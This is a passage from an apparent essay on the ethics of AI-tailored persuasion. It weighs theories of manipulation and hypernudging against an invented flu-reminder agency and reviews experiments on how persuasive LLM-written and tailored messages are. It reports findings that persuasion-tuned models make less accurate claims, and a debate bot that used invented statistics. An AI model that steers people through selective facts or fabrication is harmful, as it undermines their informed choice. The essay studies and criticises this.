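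The agency cannot justify its choice of a fact merely by pointing out that a text has room for only two or three. People defend Carolyn's cafeteria in the same way, by saying that some selection is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this kind of defence with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview. He cannot avoid bumping into other passengers, and he takes the opportunity to push a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse the push. The comparison is unfair to the agency in one respect, since Jones harms his rival and the agency is trying to help, but the objection to the defence applies to both.

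The agency might have chosen the fact most relevant to the parent's decision, or the fact most likely to get her to book. These are often the same, but suppose her records also show that she has asthma, which makes flu more dangerous for her, and that parents respond more strongly to worries about their children than about themselves. A nurse who chose by relevance would mention the asthma, but a system that chose by expected bookings would leave it out. The message would still be true and give her a good reason to get vaccinated, but the agency would be steering her by using what it knew about her to decide which of her reasons she thought about. The transparency tests therefore still apply to the agency's rule for selecting facts, and the parent cannot read that rule.

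It also matters what the parent wanted beforehand. Bovens finds a nudge less worrying when it brings people's actions into line with their overall preferences, for instance when they have been putting something off, and more worrying when it moves them towards something they do not think is in their interest. A parent who has thought about the vaccine and decided against it has more to complain about than one who has been meaning to book for weeks, but the system counts a booking from either in the same way.

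### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about whether steering of this kind is manipulation. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decision-making, where the target is unaware of the influence or the manipulator undermines assumptions people can usually rely on. On their account, people can manipulate someone by telling the truth. In their example, a woman who loves martinis but worries about gaining weight plans an evening of drinking that she agrees is a bad idea. Her friends share accurate articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing she is likely to see them, and she decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation because she acted on her friends' plan without knowing about it. If other friends openly parade fine martinis in front of her, they are tempting her but not manipulating her.

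The flu message partly resembles both the calorie articles and the graphic warnings on cigarette packets. Susser and colleagues do not consider the warnings hidden, since most people can tell why they are there and roughly how they work. The parent can likewise tell who wrote to her and why, but she may well assume, wrongly, that the agency sent everyone the same text. On their account, hidden influence is more worrying when it exploits a vulnerability or targets an individual, and the agency does both if it uses her anxiety to get a booking. The message might still not count as hidden influence, because Susser and colleagues require the hiding to be intentional. The agency meets that condition if it drafted a sentence about the profile and deleted it for fear of losing bookings, but not if it never thought of mentioning the profile.

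Klenk objects that this account leaves open what has to be hidden. It could be the outcome the sender wants, the psychological mechanism, or how the sender produced the message. The parent knows the outcome, can partly guess the mechanism and knows nothing about how the agency produced the text, so the verdict depends on which of these must be hidden. If it is how the message was produced, any AI-written text counts as manipulative unless the sender discloses that AI wrote it, which seems too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative, defended by Radim Belohrad, on which the sender's intent has to be covert. On that view the agency isn't manipulating the parent, because its intent is obvious. Klenk adds that some manipulation is open, as when a company makes a subscription exhausting to cancel.

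On Klenk's own account, influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect and the means were not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the other person. Manipulators do not have to hide anything or want to trick anyone; it is enough that they use whatever works. An automated system can work this way without anybody intending it, for example when a company lets software test versions of a web page and keep the one that sells most.

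On this account, whether the flu message is manipulative depends on its history. In the first week, the model follows an instruction to choose facts that suit each person, which could be a way of showing people the reasons they have. The agency then adjusts its instructions every week based on bookings. By the twentieth week, the best explanation of why anxious parents get messages about their children may be that those messages lead to more bookings. In that case, only the later message would be manipulative, even if the wording was the same in both weeks.

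Klenk suggests checking by comparing what the sender actually sent with what the sender would have sent to this person if the aim had been to reveal reasons. If the parent has asthma, the comparison counts against the agency. If she doesn't, the two messages might be the same, and the agency would pass even if it had optimised only for bookings. Someone must also decide what the ideal message would have been. Klenk accepts that this ideal needs more detail, and that the account might imply that every generative AI system is manipulative.

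In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein distinguishes manipulation from unobjectionable influence, in which he includes nudges. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) defines manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Such influence often relies on trickery or concealment, but open influence can also fail to respect that capacity. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he told his interviewer that he had worked on the book for 15 years and that, with two children and two dogs, he did not know how he would cope if people disliked it. He then pointed out that this was manipulation. Klenk discusses a digital health assistant that looks up what a user has bought and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". The user can see that the remark is personal,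 but that does not make it more respectful.

The flu message does better by this standard. It gives the parent a reason she can consider for as long as she likes, and it is not meant to shame her. It would do worse if it left out something she needed to know. In his earlier article, Sunstein wrote that manipulation arises when people can justly complain that they had no fair chance to decide for themselves, and that it is often distinguished by a "justified sense of ex post betrayal". A parent with asthma could make that complaint, because the agency knew that flu was more dangerous for her and wrote only about her child. A parent without asthma might dislike the profiling, but she would find it harder to name anything relevant to her decision that the agency had kept from her.

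The standard is not exact, because deciding what respect requires involves a judgement about values. Susser and colleagues made a similar criticism of an earlier version of Sunstein's definition, on which manipulation fails to engage people's reflection "sufficiently", because deciding how much is sufficient already involves such a judgement. Finding that the message is manipulative also wouldn't settle whether the agency should stop. Sunstein regards manipulation as only presumptively wrong and thinks that a doctor might be right to manipulate a patient to reduce a serious health risk. Klenk, too, leaves open whether the benefits of a public-health message could outweigh its manipulative method.

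### Doctors and friends

A family doctor who knew that the parent was anxious and had a small child would probably mention the child too, and would not begin by saying, "I chose this argument because you are anxious." Friends also adapt their advice to the person they are talking to, usually without saying so. If the doctor and the friends do nothing wrong, it is hard to see why the agency owes the parent an explanation.

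One answer is that doctors and friends sometimes do act wrongly in this way. On Susser and colleagues' account, the friends who shared the calorie articles did. A doctor who words a treatment's risks so that the patient will agree to it may be another example. But most tailored advice between people is harmless, so a defender of disclosure needs to explain how the agency's position differs.

Part of the difference is the relationship between sender and recipient. Bovens imagines someone who chooses a "nudging partner" and regards the nudging, consciously or not, as one of the partner's good points. This person has little reason to object when the partner arranges the fridge so that the healthy food is easy to reach. Many patients have likewise chosen their doctor, who is responsible for their health in general, including their asthma. The parent did not choose the agency's system, which counts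 only bookings. The minority who voted against being nudged did not consent to it just because voters elected the government the agency serves.

Patients also know roughly what their doctor knows about them. The parent expects the doctor to have read her notes and to draw on them, and the doctor knows she expects this, so she would learn little from an announcement. She has no similar expectation about the questions she typed into a website. This difference could shrink if people came to assume that every official message drew on their records. An agency that said nothing would then mislead fewer of them, though they still would not know which records it had used.

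A patient can also question or correct her doctor. She can ask, "Would you say that if I had no children?", or explain that she isn't anxious and was looking something up for her mother. The doctor can then change the advice, and the patient can judge the doctor partly by the reply. A one-way text gives its recipient no way to correct a mistaken profile.

A chatbot would let her reply, but the operator could use her replies to tailor the next argument. Jones and Bergen point out that systems built on language models can prompt users for information and delay an argument until they have enough to present it effectively. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, asks whether a system that only simulates understanding could ever permissibly influence people for their own good. If the doctor's permission to tailor depends on actually understanding the patient, adding a chat window would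 not give the agency the same permission.

### The seller and the campaign

The air-purifier company and the political campaign use the same system as the agency. The parent can see the aim of each message but not how the sender selected its argument, so in-principle token transparency gives the same result for all three. The results of the other tests vary with the sender's purpose and with what the message leaves out.

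| Standard | Health agency | Seller of air purifiers | Political campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity principle | Probably passes if the agency selects facts by relevance | Doubtful if the company has to admit looking for anxious parents | Passes if the candidate could defend the selection to all the voters concerned |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Manipulative if the agency deliberately hides the profiling | The same | The same, but more serious because it affects a vote |
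| Indifference to revealing reasons (Klenk) | Depends on how far bookings have determined the wording | Manipulative if the company uses whatever argument sells | Manipulative if the campaign uses whatever promise wins pledges |
| Respect for reflective choice (Sunstein) | Mostly respectful, unless the message omits something the parent needs | Disrespectful if it exaggerates a minor problem | Disrespectful if it hides a cost that matters to the voter |

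Flu vaccination benefits most of the people the agency writes to, so even a badly chosen reason usually leads them to a sensible decision. But an air purifier is worth its price only in some homes. A message about cleaner air in a child's bedroom appeals to the same worry as the flu message, and it may persuade a parent whose child's bedroom already has clean air. Sunstein's 2015 article describes this kind of case, in which sellers draw attention to a real feature of a product and make it seem far more important than it is. He thinks the ethical objections grow stronger as the manipulator's motives become more self-interested.

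But most people know that a seller wants their money and read advertisements with that in mind. They may read a health agency's message with less suspicion, which gives the agency more power over them if it selects its facts badly. The parent can also know that a company wants to make a sale without knowing that it has found out what she worries about. In the 2026 interview, Sunstein said that algorithms "very aware of each individual's vulnerability" can be used to manipulate people into buying things. He thought the right response might be disclosure and social norms, or law.

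The campaign's messages raise a further problem, because someone who votes for one promise also votes for the rest of the programme. Suppose the candidate intends to pay for the school nurses with a new charge on small businesses. The self-employed man's message about simpler tax forms is accurate, but it leaves out the part of the programme he would most want to know about. He could find the charge if he thought to read the programme.

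Susser and colleagues suggest that people might tolerate some outside influence on what they buy but probably want less on how they vote, since democratic institutions should reflect decisions that citizens make for themselves. *Manipulation in Politics* similarly argues that manipulation appears to undermine the consent that democratic legitimacy depends on. Susser and colleagues apply their account to Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used Facebook data to profile voters. They call its practices manipulative regardless of how well those practices worked, partly because the people who saw its advertisements were unlikely to know that the firm had tailored them, or how.

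The candidate could still meet the publicity principle in an ordinary case. If the two promises are compatible, she could read both messages aloud to the parent and the self-employed man together and explain why she sent them different ones. If the programme includes the charge on small businesses, she would have to explain to the self-employed man why his message did not mention it.

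## The tests applied to millions of different messages

The candidate who wrote to the parent and the self-employed man could read both messages aloud and explain why they differed. She could not do that with a million messages, and neither could the health agency, whose officials do not read the texts before the agency sends them. This is a problem for the publicity principle, because nobody can sensibly promise to defend a text they have never seen.

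### What the sender would have to publish

A sender could disclose its goal, its instructions to the model, the data it uses, the inferences it draws from them, or the messages themselves. The goal is the easiest to publish and reveals the least. The instructions reveal more because they would show critics whether the sender limits the model to approved facts or tells it to look for signs of worry.

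If the agency published what it knew about each recipient, it would expose private information and harm the people the test is meant to protect. Even a message alone can identify its recipient if it mentions a sick child and a particular clinic. The agency would therefore have to disclose different information to different people.

| What the sender discloses | Who could see it | What a critic could learn | What would stay hidden |
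|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Everyone | What the sender wants people to do | How it tries to get them to do it |
| Instructions | Everyone | Which facts and techniques the sender allows | What the model does with them |
| Data | Everyone for the kinds of data, each recipient for their own record | Whether the sender uses, say, questions typed into a website | Which details affected a message |
| Inferences | Everyone for the list of labels, each recipient for their own | Whether the system looks for anxious people | How a label changed the wording |
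| Messages | Auditors, or everyone once the sender has removed identifying details | The actual words, and how they differ between groups | Why the model chose them |

*Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) proposes a standard for algorithms that help make decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. Under this standard, the public should learn what goal the system serves and why it is worth pursuing, how the designers turned that goal into something measurable, and how well the system performs in tests. For the flu agency, disclosing how the goal is measured would be the most revealing, because it would show that the system counts bookings rather than better health.

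Loi and colleagues think that explanations of single decisions cannot explain or justify the practice behind them. The agency could accurately tell the parent that she would have received a different message if she had no children, but she still would not know why the agency sorts people by their worries, or whether it should.

### Defensible instructions and indefensible messages

Suppose one recipient's husband died of flu last winter, and she later asked on the agency's website whether she could have infected him. The system infers that she will respond to arguments about protecting others. Her message says that people can pass on flu before they have symptoms, and that vaccination can lower the risk of giving it to someone you love.

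This case is also invented, but nothing in it breaks the agency's rules. Both facts are on the approved list, and the model chose them to suit the reader, as instructed. The agency could defend its goal and its instructions, and it could defend each of the two sentences if they appeared in a leaflet for everybody, but it could hardly defend sending them to her. It could add a rule about bereavement, but only if somebody thought of the case in advance or heard about it afterwards.

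Mills and Sætra (2022), in *The autonomous choice architect*, observe that algorithms with an objective increasingly arrange choices, a job people used to do. The official who has to defend the widow's message did not choose its argument and may learn of it only from her complaint.

An innocent instruction can also produce messages that are objectionable only as a group. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, had three language models write short messages about energy and climate for readers of a given gender and age. The messages took the same position for all readers, either for fossil fuels or for clean energy. Messages for men and younger people tended to be more assertive, while those for women and older people tended to be warmer and more hedged. The differences grew when the prompt also specified a theme and a region, as a real campaign's prompt might.

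One of Islam's measures was an index of how forceful the wording was, based on three features: verbs that present people as active, words of certainty such as "will" rather than hedges such as "might", and commands. When the prompts included more context, messages for men scored higher than messages for women, though the index doesn't measure how many readers a message persuades. A woman who received a warm, tentative message would have no reason to complain about it unless she could see what the model wrote for men.

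A sender may not need to be able to defend every message. Loi and colleagues argue that if a system serves justifiable goals to a justifiable degree, and people use it consistently, then all its decisions are justified, including those based on wrong predictions. By this reasoning, the agency has to defend the system and its error rate but need not apologise for each misdirected text. That seems right for a childless man who gets the message about protecting a child, but wrong for the widow, because the system may have predicted her response correctly and she objects instead to how the agency used her grief.

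### What a random audit can find

If the agency cannot read everything, it can read a sample. Suppose, again as an invented example, that one message in 1,000 is objectionable. In a campaign of a million messages, 1,000 people receive one. An auditor who reads $n$ messages chosen at random will miss all of them with probability

$$(1 - 0.001)^n$$

A check of 500 messages would find nothing wrong about 61 percent of the time, even in a system this flawed, and the agency could then truthfully announce that result. With 3,000 messages the probability falls to about 5 percent. Reading that many at a minute each would take 50 hours, which a public agency could manage.

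The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every objectionable message they read. If they recognise only half, an audit of 3,000 messages will find none about 22 percent of the time. An auditor could easily overlook the widow's message, because its two sentences seem unremarkable unless they are read alongside her record. Auditors therefore need the recipient's data as well as the text. They would also have to compare groups to find the kind of pattern that Islam found.

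Auditors can do much better if they know which groups to check. Suppose all 1,000 objectionable messages went to people in a group of 10,000 who were recently bereaved. One in ten of the group's messages is then objectionable, and an auditor who reads 50 of them at random has only about a 0.5 percent chance of missing every objectionable one. But the agency would first have to suspect that bereaved people were at risk. A sensible audit would combine a random sample of all messages with closer reading of those sent to groups that someone has reason to worry about.

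### Small effects on each person and a large total

Another invented example shows what the agency might gain in return. Among a million people, 40 percent would get vaccinated without any message, 42 percent with a generic message, and 43 percent with a tailored one. Tailoring therefore produces 10,000 more vaccinations than the generic message, though it raises the average person's chance of getting vaccinated by only one percentage point.

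Nobody could identify those 10,000 people. Of the 430,000 who got vaccinated, 400,000 would have done so anyway. If tailoring put no one off, it made the difference for about 2.3 percent of those vaccinated. But the average would be the same if tailoring had, for example, brought in 15,000 people and put off 5,000.

A recipient might reasonably think a one-point change is too small to complain about, even if it adds up to 10,000 vaccinations, which the agency can reasonably consider a success. For a political campaign, 10,000 votes could decide a close election. Token transparency and ease of resistance concern one person facing one influence, so neither accounts for the total. The publicity principle can, because it applies to the whole policy. If one tailored message in 1,000 is objectionable and the generic message is harmless, the agency has to defend a policy that produces 10,000 extra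 vaccinations and 1,000 objectionable messages.

### Hypernudging

The legal scholar Karen Yeung thinks that this kind of reach changes the ethics of nudging. A speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, whereas a single change to a Facebook algorithm can affect millions of people at once. In *‘Hypernudge’* (2016), she uses the title word for nudges that an operator personalises and continuously updates using large amounts of data.

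Yeung describes information flowing in three directions. The person's own behaviour changes what the system shows them next. The operator receives data that it can store and use for other purposes. Trends across the population change what each individual sees. In the flu example, the agency could write differently to the parent because she ignored last year's reminder, keep her response to use in a campaign about another disease, and change her next message based on what other anxious parents did.

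Yeung doubts that notices can make this acceptable. She considers a social network that tilts what users see towards its favoured political candidates. A notice in which the company said only that the algorithm serves its commercial success would be too vague to authorise this. If the company openly said that the algorithm encourages users to favour its candidates, people who read the notice and stayed could perhaps count as having consented, but few people read such notices. Yeung cites an estimate that people would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy policies they encounter online. A shorter notice would leave out details that people need to decide.

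Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, argues that neither personalisation nor hiddenness distinguishes a hypernudge from an ordinary nudge. He gives the example of a series of text messages to American school students about applying for financial aid. A short computer script checked how far each student had got and sent the appropriate reminder, so the messages were personalised but hardly needed big data. People had also worried about hidden nudges long before anyone used the term "hypernudge".

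Mills defines hypernudges as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback". A speed hump has no further effect on a driver who takes it too fast, but a navigation app immediately gives a new instruction to a driver who ignores it, and another if the driver ignores that. Mills thinks these repeated responses make hypernudges more tiring to avoid and harder to understand, and expose people to continual experiments.

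By his definition, one tailored flu reminder is not a hypernudge. It would become part of one if the agency kept writing to everyone who had not booked and chose each new argument based on which earlier ones had failed. The parent can easily ignore one text, as the definition of a nudge requires, but a tenth text, chosen because she did not respond to the other nine, is harder to ignore.

Mills's definition also helps with a weakness in Yeung's case. Yeung calls these techniques "extraordinarily strong", but she bases this largely on how they work and how many people they reach. As in the example of the million recipients, an operator may greatly affect a total while only slightly influencing any one person. Repetition could increase the influence on each person, but this would need to be tested in experiments.

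### Koralus on the loss of a shared experience

The philosopher Philipp Koralus argues in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) that personalised nudges could damage public debate. In his example, one person sees health warnings on sugary drinks and another does not, so they lack the common experience from which a political argument about the warnings could start. He also imagines the extreme case, in which everyone is nudged differently and shares only a notice that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest". He compares such notices to cookie banners. He concludes that personalised nudges fail Sunstein's own standard, that officials owe citizens transparency.

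His other argument is about how societies learn. Every nudge relies on a model of how the world works and what is good for people, and the model may be wrong or go out of date. Science and markets correct mistakes because many people try different things and see what happens. If people make more of their decisions through a central AI system, Koralus thinks, they will have fewer chances to discover that its model is wrong. The system could update its own model and values, but then citizens would have even less say. He warns of "soft totalitarianism" and would prefer personal AI systems that ask people questions and help them think for themselves.

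The first argument applies directly to the flu messages. It is also a problem for Ivanković and Engelen's register of nudges, which relies on fairly stable techniques. But people can all know a rule even if it affects each of them differently. Taxpayers argue about tax law although they pay different amounts, because they can read the law and compare examples. If the agency published its instructions and a large sample of messages, the public could debate them in the same way. Koralus's objection is much stronger against an agency that publishes only a general notice.

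The argument about learning fits an assistant that helps people with most of their decisions better than it fits a yearly flu reminder. It also counts against uniform nudges, since a single national leaflet presents the same model to everyone. Koralus acknowledges that researchers find it hard to produce large framing effects, and that some see no evidence for nudges after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. If nudges are that weak, the claim that AI nudging would undermine people's judgement needs more argument. He could reply that the number of decisions matters more than the strength of each nudge, but this is a prediction about a future in which AI systems advise people on nearly everything.

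### When the power to nudge is under democratic control

Koralus's worry about central control resembles an older one in political philosophy. In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt (2017) discusses what he calls alien control, which exists when someone has power to influence your life and you do not control that power. It can exist even if they never use the power, or use it only for your good. Schmidt borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which someone who wants to eat less sugar gives their partner the key to the sweet cupboard but can get it back with a day's notice. The partner interferes with what the person eats, but only on that person's terms.

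Schmidt argues that a government's power to nudge can meet the same standard if it is transparent and democratically controlled. He takes his test for transparency from Bovens's watchful person, and adds that it must hold both before and after the government introduces a nudge. Democratic control requires elections, courts and regulators that can check the government, and citizens who can contest its decisions. Not everyone has to keep watch personally, because a patients' association or a consumer group can do so for them.

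Schmidt supports this with a comparison to car safety regulations. Few buyers could list the regulations that shaped their car, but they could find out about them, and nobody thinks them sinister. The comparison fits the agency's instructions, which a citizen could also look up, but it fits the messages less well. A regulation applies to every car of a certain kind, whereas no rule contains the wording of the parent's message. Schmidt grants that people may find individual cases of framing hard to spot even when other nudges are easy to recognise.

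The health agency could still come close to meeting Schmidt's conditions. It could publish its instructions before each campaign, let a patients' group inspect the messages, and answer questions in parliament. Schmidt is fairly optimistic about customised nudges when people can choose how they are nudged, because this gives them direct control. The agency could let the parent choose a plain reminder in future. Schmidt also notes that customising nudges reduces privacy.

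Schmidt holds that companies' nudges, by contrast, typically meet neither condition, since companies rarely publish their marketing strategies and answer to shareholders more than to customers. The air-purifier company's power is limited because its customers can buy elsewhere, but a customer who never learns that the company looked for anxious parents has no particular reason to leave.

Schmidt proposes more public nudging. Governments could ban private nudges and replace them, regulate default settings, or counteract advertising with measures such as traffic-light labels on food. This assumes that governments themselves meet his conditions. An agency that tailored messages in secret would add its own uncontrolled power to that of the companies.

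Political campaigns fall between the two. Voters can reject a candidate in an election, which gives them a kind of control that customers do not have over a company's managers. But the campaign uses its messages to influence how they vote. Rival candidates and journalists can contest what a campaign says if they can see it.

### Messages that are true separately and misleading together

If nobody can compare a campaign's messages, the campaign can lead two groups to expect incompatible things without telling either of them anything false, which a public campaign cannot do. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2025) shows with a mathematical model how this could win an election.

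Policies lie on a line from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and the current policy is at 0. One group of voters has its ideal policy at −0.2, and the other at 0.4. A voter's dissatisfaction with a policy is the square of its distance from the voter's ideal. A challenger needs the support of both groups. Voters do not know the challenger's policy, $x$, which is equally likely to be anywhere on the line. The challenger cannot lie but can be vague by naming any range that contains $x$.

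If everyone hears the same message, the challenger cannot win. Any message that makes the left-wing voters willing to give up the current policy makes the right-wing voters want to keep it, and the reverse. Suppose instead that the challenger writes to the groups separately. Whenever it is true, the left-wing voters hear that $x$ is between −0.4 and 0.2. The right-wing voters hear, whenever that is true, that $x$ is between −0.4 and 0.8. For each group, the average cost over its range is the same as the cost of the current policy:

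$$E[(x+0.2)^2] = 0.04 = 0.2^2, \qquad E[(x-0.4)^2] = 0.16 = 0.4^2$$

Both groups are then barely willing to support the challenger. Both messages are true when $x$ lies between −0.4 and 0.2, which is 30 percent of the line, so targeting raises the chance of winning from zero to 30 percent. The left-wing voters now expect a policy of about −0.1, and the right-wing voters expect one of about 0.2. Whenever the challenger wins, one group gets a policy it likes less than the one it voted to replace, unless $x$ is exactly 0.

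In this model, voters already understand the challenger's strategy and know that the other group receives a different message, but they don't see what that message says. If the right-wing voters could read what the left-wing voters had received, they would learn that $x$ is at most 0.2 and vote to keep the current policy. Telling recipients that a campaign has tailored their messages would therefore not solve the problem. Titova proposes publicising all campaign advertisements.

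The model leaves out some protections that real elections have. Only the challenger sends targeted messages, and no rival tells each group what the other has heard. Its voters also do not ask why people with opposite views support the same candidate. The model proves that true but selective messages can have this effect, but it does not show how often they do.

The publicity principle should therefore require a sender to defend its messages together. A candidate might be able to defend each message to the person who received it but not all of them to the whole electorate. One way to check is to ask whether each group would still accept its own message after reading the others. The flu agency's messages can pass, because the parent still has the same reasons to get vaccinated after she reads about lost working days.

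### The case for tailoring

Treating everyone alike also has disadvantages. Koralus cites a study in which warning labels on sugary drinks had little effect on people with poor self-control, the group they were mainly supposed to help. The labels had more effect on people who did not have this problem and who disliked them. Sunstein has suggested that AI could reduce such mismatches by personalising nudges.

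Calboli and Engelen (2025), in *AI-enhanced nudging in public policy*, argue that personalisation could make nudges more respectful of people's own ends. They consider two ways AI might help: by identifying what each person prefers, and by choosing the technique to which that person is most susceptible. The first is easier to defend. A system that knew people's preferences could send a well-timed reminder to a man who had been meaning to get vaccinated and leave alone a woman who had thought about it and decided against it, but the flu agency's system does neither.

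Choosing the most effective technique for each person helps that person only if the system is right about what they want. Otherwise it just makes it easier for the sender to steer them. Calboli and Engelen also warn that governments cannot just copy the private sector's successes. They expect AI nudges to be less effective in public policy, and mistakes to have more serious consequences.

*Hyperpersonalisation* (2025), a report by the Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, cites a field experiment in which personalised alerts to bank customers who were about to overdraw reduced the fees they paid. Most customers would presumably welcome that. The regulator also describes how the same methods could go wrong, for instance if an app gave savings and investments less prominence for people in poorer postcodes. The firms it spoke to still personalise very little. They are cautious about letting generative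 AI produce content automatically, and the regulator thinks this caution is right.

The AFM wants customers to be able to turn personalisation off at any time, for each application. If the parent's message offered this through a link to the standard version, she could compare the two and notice that hers left out the fact about asthma, without needing to see a stranger's phone. She would still not know why it was left out.

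The regulator says that personalisation gives it more content to supervise and makes that content less visible. Yet much ordinary persuasion is even less visible. A nurse who telephones patients about flu may leave only a short note of each call, and if one call in 1,000 is cruel, perhaps only the patient will know. A system that generates messages can store each one with the instructions, data and model that produced it. Auditors can then search the collection for messages to bereaved people. They can also change one detail of a record and see how the text changes, much as Islam did with gender and age, which is impossible with a nurse's conversation. But the stored records would hold much sensitive information, and they would do little to hold the agency to account unless someone outside it had the right to read them.

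## Experiments on whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive

The example of a million recipients assumed that a tailored flu message persuades slightly more people than a generic one. Researchers have run many experiments on whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive. Their results differ, partly because they compared tailored messages with different alternatives.

### The comparison that isolates tailoring

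Suppose the health agency sends tailored reminders to half its patients and nothing to the rest, and the first group books more vaccinations. Some of those patients booked because they got a reminder at all, and others because of a clear argument that would have worked on anybody. Let $Y_0$ be the share of people who book without a message, $Y_g$ the share who book after a generic message, and $Y_t$ the share who book after a tailored one. Then

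$$Y_t - Y_0 = (Y_g - Y_0) + (Y_t - Y_g)$$

The trial measures the left-hand side, but only the last term is the effect of tailoring. To estimate that term, the agency needs a third group that gets a generic message of the same quality, ideally written by the same model with the same instructions but without the personal data.

Many studies use a different comparison. Some compare tailored text by a language model with generic text by a person, which mixes the effect of tailoring with differences in writing quality. Others compare a message that fits the reader with one that fits somebody else. If the matching message does better, that may only mean that the mismatched one put people off.

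The hardest test is to compare tailoring with the single message that works best for everybody. Ben Tappin, David Rand and colleagues did this with video advertisements in 2022, according to MIT News' *Study*, a university press article. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people either watched one advertisement, for an American immigration bill or a universal basic income, or read only basic information. The researchers used the results to train a model to predict which advertisement would work on whom. They then showed each of more than 5,000 other people the advertisement that had done best overall, one chosen at random, or the one that the model picked for them. The tailoring consisted of choosing an existing advertisement based on each person's data, without writing new text.

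Choosing which advertisement each person sees by one characteristic, such as party affiliation, could be 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the single best advertisement. Using up to four characteristics added no further benefit. The benefit differed considerably between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign.

### The first experiments with language models

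In 2024 three groups published tests of text written by language models. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, by Matz, Teeny and colleagues, reports seven experiments with 1,788 people in total. The researchers gave ChatGPT short prompts that named or described a psychological characteristic, and asked it to write appeals on subjects such as consumer products and climate action. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, by Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), summarises the result as a consistent advantage for tailored messages over generic ones. The advantage was clearest for extraversion and openness to experience, and in some cases people also said they would pay more for the product.

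Simchon and colleagues, in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, warned of a scalable "manipulation machine". In two of their four studies, readers found political advertisements that matched their level of openness more persuasive than advertisements that did not. This does not establish that matched advertisements are more persuasive than neutral ones. The other two studies showed that software could produce and check matched advertisements in large numbers.

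In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts directly compared tailored messages with generic ones. They recruited 8,587 people and built a website that passed participants' demographic and political details to GPT-4, which wrote each of them a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. Other participants read a message that GPT-4 had written without any personal data. The tailored messages raised support for the policy by 4.83 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.20, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Without the generic messages, the researchers could still have reported truthfully that tailored messages shift opinion by nearly five points, but they would have wrongly attributed the effect of GPT-4's ordinary writing to tailoring.

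### Debates with a chatbot

Personal data might help more in a conversation, where a model can adapt its arguments to each reply. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64 percent of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81 percent higher than with a human opponent.

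Both figures compare GPT-4 with human opponents who had no personal data, so they combine the effect of the data with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a person. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) does not make this clear when it describes the result as language models being about 80 percent more persuasive when they had their opponent's demographics. Without the data, GPT-4 also did somewhat better than people, though not by a statistically significant margin. The results with and without the data can still be close together, so the difference in significance is weak evidence that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive.

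Timm and colleagues ran a small experiment in which 33 people debated GPT-4o-mini. A plain version of the model moved participants 0.78 points towards its side on a seven-point scale, while a version given their demographics and personality scores moved them 0.48 points. The margin of error on each figure was almost half a point, so the personal data may have made no difference. However, the researchers noticed that the tailored version used much of its replies to sympathise with participants and restate their opinions, which left less room for facts. A third version moved people 1.15 points, but it combined personal data with invented statistics and a private discussion among three copies of the model, so it is unclear which of these helped.

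In a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring added less than one percentage point of opinion change. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, but none of those methods needed a profile of the recipient.

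Pooling the published studies does not yet show whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans, although the results varied widely from study to study. Only one of the 12 comparisons involved tailoring, and it came from the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran.

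### Donation appeals

Two experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* included all three kinds of message: generic, correctly tailored and wrongly tailored. The first had 658 participants and the second had 642. Each participant read six short appeals for cancer charities and could keep a ten-cent bonus or give some of it away. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the appeals. In the first experiment, students and graduates with training in behavioural science wrote the rest. In the second, the researchers asked members of the public to write for people like themselves and offered a prize for the most effective appeals.

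The tailored appeals used the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. To make the wrongly tailored appeals, the researchers reversed the profile, so an older, religious, right-wing man read an appeal meant for a young, non-religious, left-wing woman.

In the first experiment, correctly tailored appeals raised no more money than generic ones, but more than wrongly tailored ones. In the second, tailored appeals raised more than generic ones. The second experiment's averages show how much the result depends on the measure used and the appeals compared.

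| Measure | Generic | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus given per appeal, all writers | 11.1% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Rated persuasiveness from 1 to 7, GPT-4.5's appeals | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 |
| Rated persuasiveness from 1 to 7, people's appeals | 4.40 | 4.53 | 4.44 |

GPT-4.5's correctly tailored appeals were rated 0.38 points higher than its wrongly tailored ones, but its generic appeals did just as well as the correctly tailored ones. The whole difference therefore came from wrong profiles lowering the ratings. A researcher who compared only the two tailored versions would have mistakenly concluded that tailoring improved the ratings.

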